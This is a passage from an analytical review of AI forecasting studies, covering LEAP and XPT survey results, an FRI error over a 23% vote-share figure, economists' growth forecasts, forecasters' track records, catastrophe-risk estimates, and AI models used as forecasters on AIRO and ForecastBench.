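This disagreement is much smaller than the one in the XPT, where the median AI expert's probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's. The two results are compatible, because the questions in the first LEAP waves were about how fast AI would improve and spread, mostly by 2030 or 2040, and not about extinction. In the 2023 study, too, both sides expected powerful AI but disagreed about what it would do. But LEAP's experts are also different people from the XPT's, with many more economists and policy researchers, so the change of topic may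 not explain the whole difference.

The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts and more on 21%. Its median forecast was that AI would assist 10% of work hours in 2030. It gave AI a 43% chance of becoming at least a technology of the century, 20 points below the experts.

Murphy and colleagues found no consistent differences between the four kinds of expert. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This result counts against the common belief that economists doubt AI and industry staff are overly enthusiastic about it. It is weaker evidence that the groups agree, because each had only about 70 to 120 members and a modest difference could easily go undetected.

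The heads of AI companies expected far more from AI than the LEAP experts did. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and in May 2025 he said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. Elon Musk agreed with a claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2%, less than the 6.8% implied by the past trend. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the leaders' statements are not directly comparable with LEAP's questions. Their summary, that the leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, also makes the leaders sound more united than they were. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom they quote, said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years.

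### The 23% error

FRI misdescribed the figure that was the most direct evidence for the gap between experts and company leaders. In the version of the paper released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid progress" scenario, but the panellists had answered a different question.

The survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Under moderate progress, AI can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. Under rapid progress, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, research that used to take years takes days, weeks or months, AI writes prize-worthy novels, and household robots fix the plumbing.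 Respondents forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress" when FRI polls the panel, which it plans to do in December 2030 to resolve the question.

The 23% is therefore a forecast of a vote share, which differs from a probability of winning. For example, a candidate who is expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Suppose three hypothetical panellists hold the following views.

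| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| Ben | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Cleo | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Ana's answer is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%. This expected share is her best answer because FRI scores single estimates by squared error, which the average minimises. Ben and Cleo should also answer 23%, although Cleo thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Ana does. Only Ben's answer matches his own probability of rapid progress, because he expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

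Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal worked through the math and persuaded FRI that it was an error. Titotal also suspected that many panellists had answered the simpler question by mistake, since the full text ran to more than three pages and FRI's own researchers had confused the two questions. One superforecaster who took the survey admitted doing so. The 23% therefore probably mixes vote shares with probabilities, and nobody can separate them now.

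By early December 2025 FRI had corrected the paper and its announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, because asking people to predict the panel's verdict gives FRI something to score, whereas in 2030 there may be no agreed answer about how fast AI has progressed. Karger also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the paper's five main findings. That seems right for four of them, but the fifth, that experts expect much less than company leaders do, now depends on the forecasts about jobs and mathematics, which are less direct comparisons.

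Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress and that panellists had no option below it. One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Panellists' forecasts for 2030 are hard to compare if they can read the same description and disagree that much about the present.

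### The survey on AI and the economy

FRI used almost the same three scenarios in a separate survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They had contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 3% finished the survey. It took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

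This time the participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. The economists' averages were 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. Participants then forecast the US economy, first as they expected it to develop and then assuming each scenario had come true. These are the economists' median forecasts.

| | Actual expectation, 2030 | If AI progress is rapid, 2030 | Actual expectation, 2050 | If AI progress is rapid, 2050 |
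|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth (five-year average) | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 61% | 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

Growth of 2.5% is above most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s, which are around 2%, but close to the recent rate. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth no faster than in the decades after the Second World War. AI experts expected faster growth under rapid progress, at 5.3% a year by 2050. No group's median came near the roughly 30% growth that some writers on AI have discussed. Economists mostly explained their caution by noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing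 population and trade wars. Karger and colleagues suggest that some participants may also have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

The paper attributes about ten million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. The figure comes from a 4.2-point gap in the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, which is 59.2% under slow progress and 55% under rapid progress. Applied to today's 270 million adults, that gap is about 11 million people, which the paper rounds down. The figure counts everyone who has left the labour force, including people who chose to stop working, and assumes that AI has no effect in the slow scenario.

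These economists were more cautious than LEAP's experts. They expected AI to assist 10.1% of work hours in 2030, compared with 18%, and to use 4% of electricity, compared with 7%. LEAP's own economists differed little from its other experts, so profession probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The two surveys also recruited different people and took very different amounts of time.

### Do people disagree about AI or about its effects?

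The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the economists' forecasts into four parts, in the same way LEAP separates uncertainty from disagreement.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Labour force share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
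| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from each respondent's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between respondents. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy, rather than how capable AI will be. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong, at least about economists.

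The result has limited generality because it depends on how much economists think rapid progress would raise growth. If two economists agree that it would add one percentage point, but one gives it a 5% chance and the other 25%, their growth forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If they both thought it would add ten points, the same probabilities would produce forecasts two points apart. Disagreement about capabilities could therefore matter a great deal among people who expect explosive growth from advanced AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the most extreme views in the industry.

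The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those two will happen as disagreement about economics. The middle half of economists gave slow progress probabilities from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart, so that difference in probability would shift expected growth by about a quarter of a point, compared with the full point spanned by the middle half of their overall growth forecasts. Merging the scenarios probably makes disagreement about capabilities look smaller than it is, but not by enough to change the result.

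A more serious problem is that two people can imagine different things under the same label. One economist might take "rapid progress" to mean excellent software but clumsy robots, and another might take it to mean that both work perfectly. The calculation would treat the resulting gap in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction, towards faster software and slower robots. LEAP offers some support for this. When its panellists answered in February 2026, they gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's participants had, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

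## How the forecasts have changed and how accurate they have been

### The XPT's short-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI later achieved.

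| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a contest for school students. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

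Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field. The difference between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts did better on AI but did not lead overall, partly because they were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

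Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though even the median did not beat the trend formula.

FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so this record does not favour either side's forecasts for 2100. With so few questions, the analysis could have missed a modest link. The experts were closer on AI progress, but that is not a strong reason to trust them more about AI risk, because these questions were about how quickly models would get better at tests. The sceptics in the 2023 study also expected powerful AI and still thought extinction very unlikely.

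*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasting contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. As in the XPT, AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved by the second year, but superforecasters still expected slower progress than occurred.

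### How LEAP's forecasts moved

Wave 8 of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question, about AI's impact by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a 70% chance on average that AI would matter at least as much as a technology of the century, up from 63% nine months earlier.

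Some of that rise could have come from different people answering each survey, so FRI also compared the answers of those who completed both. On the ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely moved. Individual answers changed more than these averages suggest, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

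In Wave 8, FRI also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

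FRI's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI, but leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since medians of separate questions don't combine exactly. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median date of 2047.

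Another question used METR's "time horizon", the length of software task an AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. At an 80% success rate, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

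The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. These dates imply a marked slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027.

### Forecasts about a famous mathematics problem

The biggest surprise so far came from a wave 2 question about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2030.

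OpenAI's AI solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Two of the problems were thus solved within 15 months of the survey.

Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the event happening doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong. But the experts' 20% covered more than five years. If they thought each year equally likely, they were giving the event about a 4% chance of happening in the first year. Other forecasters did no better. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. But the LEAP panellists disagreed among themselves, and a quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance of it happening by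 2030.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a LEAP panellist, has compared many more forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. These are some of the comparisons from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
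| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

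Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. Of the five formal forecasts Todd assessed, three were within the range Todd had given, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Todd calls company leaders slightly too optimistic, but that understates their error, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18, up to three times as long. Todd's comparison still weakens the case for preferring the LEAP experts to the company leaders, at least on what AI can do.

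However, an early comparison will find more underestimates than overestimates. Before 2030, reviewers can find that a forecast for 2030 was too slow, because AI may already have reached the predicted level, but they can't yet find that it was too fast. The forecast for work tasks at the end of 2025 was also too low, and it doesn't have this problem because its date had already passed. The misses are also not independent, since one year of unexpectedly fast AI progress would produce most of them.

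Todd's list is strongest on benchmarks and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. Company leaders have made more dramatic predictions about jobs, but the dates they gave have not yet arrived.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about the risks of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as any five-year period in which more than a tenth of the people alive at its start die. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause one, first overall and then assuming slow or rapid AI progress by 2030.

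| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI says that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve times as likely.

These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2023 study, 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, because FRI asked about different events. The 2023 question was about extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Losing a tenth of humanity is a much less extreme outcome, so anyone should give it a higher probability than extinction in the same period. FRI also chose the 2023 participants for their opposing views, but recruited LEAP's experts more widely.

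The XPT is a closer match, since it used nearly the same threshold, the death of 10% of humanity within five years. Its median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, compared with 5% for LEAP's experts. The two groups had different members, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Panellists thought smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public gave 35%. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters' doubts about extinction do not come from a general belief that AI is safe. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

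The median expert and the median superforecaster also both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release because the models were already out.

Wave 10, in June and July 2026, turned to AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects Americans' life expectancy to reach 95 in 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. The experts also expect rapid progress to bring growth of 5% a year in advanced economies by 2050, but hardly any change in how satisfied people are with their lives. The same panel gives a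 10% chance that a disaster will kill a tenth of humanity if progress is rapid.

FRI had also used conditional forecasts in a study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025). FRI asked a panel how much the risk would rise if AI reached a stated level of skill, when AI would reach it, and how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The timing matters because AI may already have reached a level that forecasters expect years from now, in which case their higher risk estimate applies today.

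### Asking AI models instead

On 11 September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. According to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the dashboard shows the median probability. AIRO runs weekly, according to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), and covers far more combinations of event and date than human forecasters would have the patience for.

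The models gave higher chances of an AI-caused catastrophe than LEAP's experts did, using a similar definition. Their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

FRI bases its case for taking these numbers seriously on ForecastBench, its test of how well AI predicts real events. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, still found superforecasters ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI,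 also ranked above superforecasters on the market questions.

LEAP's panellists had not expected AI to match the superforecasters' score so soon. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in wave 5 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that score in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030. These forecasts were for beating the score, which is slightly harder than matching it, and many panellists added that an early win would be due in large part to how the test works.

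Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. FRI itself says its statistical adjustment for the forecasts' age becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair.

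A contest with up-to-date human forecasts gives much the same result as ForecastBench. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

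A more serious problem with the market questions is that forecasters see the market's price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse than that price and that none, including the superforecasters, demonstrably beat it. FRI's baseline models, which lack the research tools of the leading systems, scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not. Always answering 50% would score about 50. AIRO's models can search the web, so they should do better than the baseline models, but they have no comparable market price to start from when they forecast the chance that a tenth of humanity will die.

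A model could also match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still be badly wrong about catastrophes, because a large error about a rare event barely changes its score. The benchmark bases its rankings on the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened (counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't). If the true chance of an event is q and someone says p, the mistake adds (p − q)² to their score on average. Suppose LEAP's experts are right that the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is 2%. AIRO's 6% would then be three times the true chance, but the error would add only 0.0016 to its score on average. By comparison, always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25 on every question.

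AIRO also has the models estimate the risk if AI improves faster than they forecast. If the ability index reaches the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated risk of a catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42. AI models were weak on conditional questions like this in FRI's earlier test. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

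Similar answers from several models also don't count as independent opinions. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models without web search for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers who had been asked the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they were probably repeating their training data. AIRO's four models come from only two companies and can look up published forecasts, so their estimates may partly repeat those of the people FRI has already surveyed.
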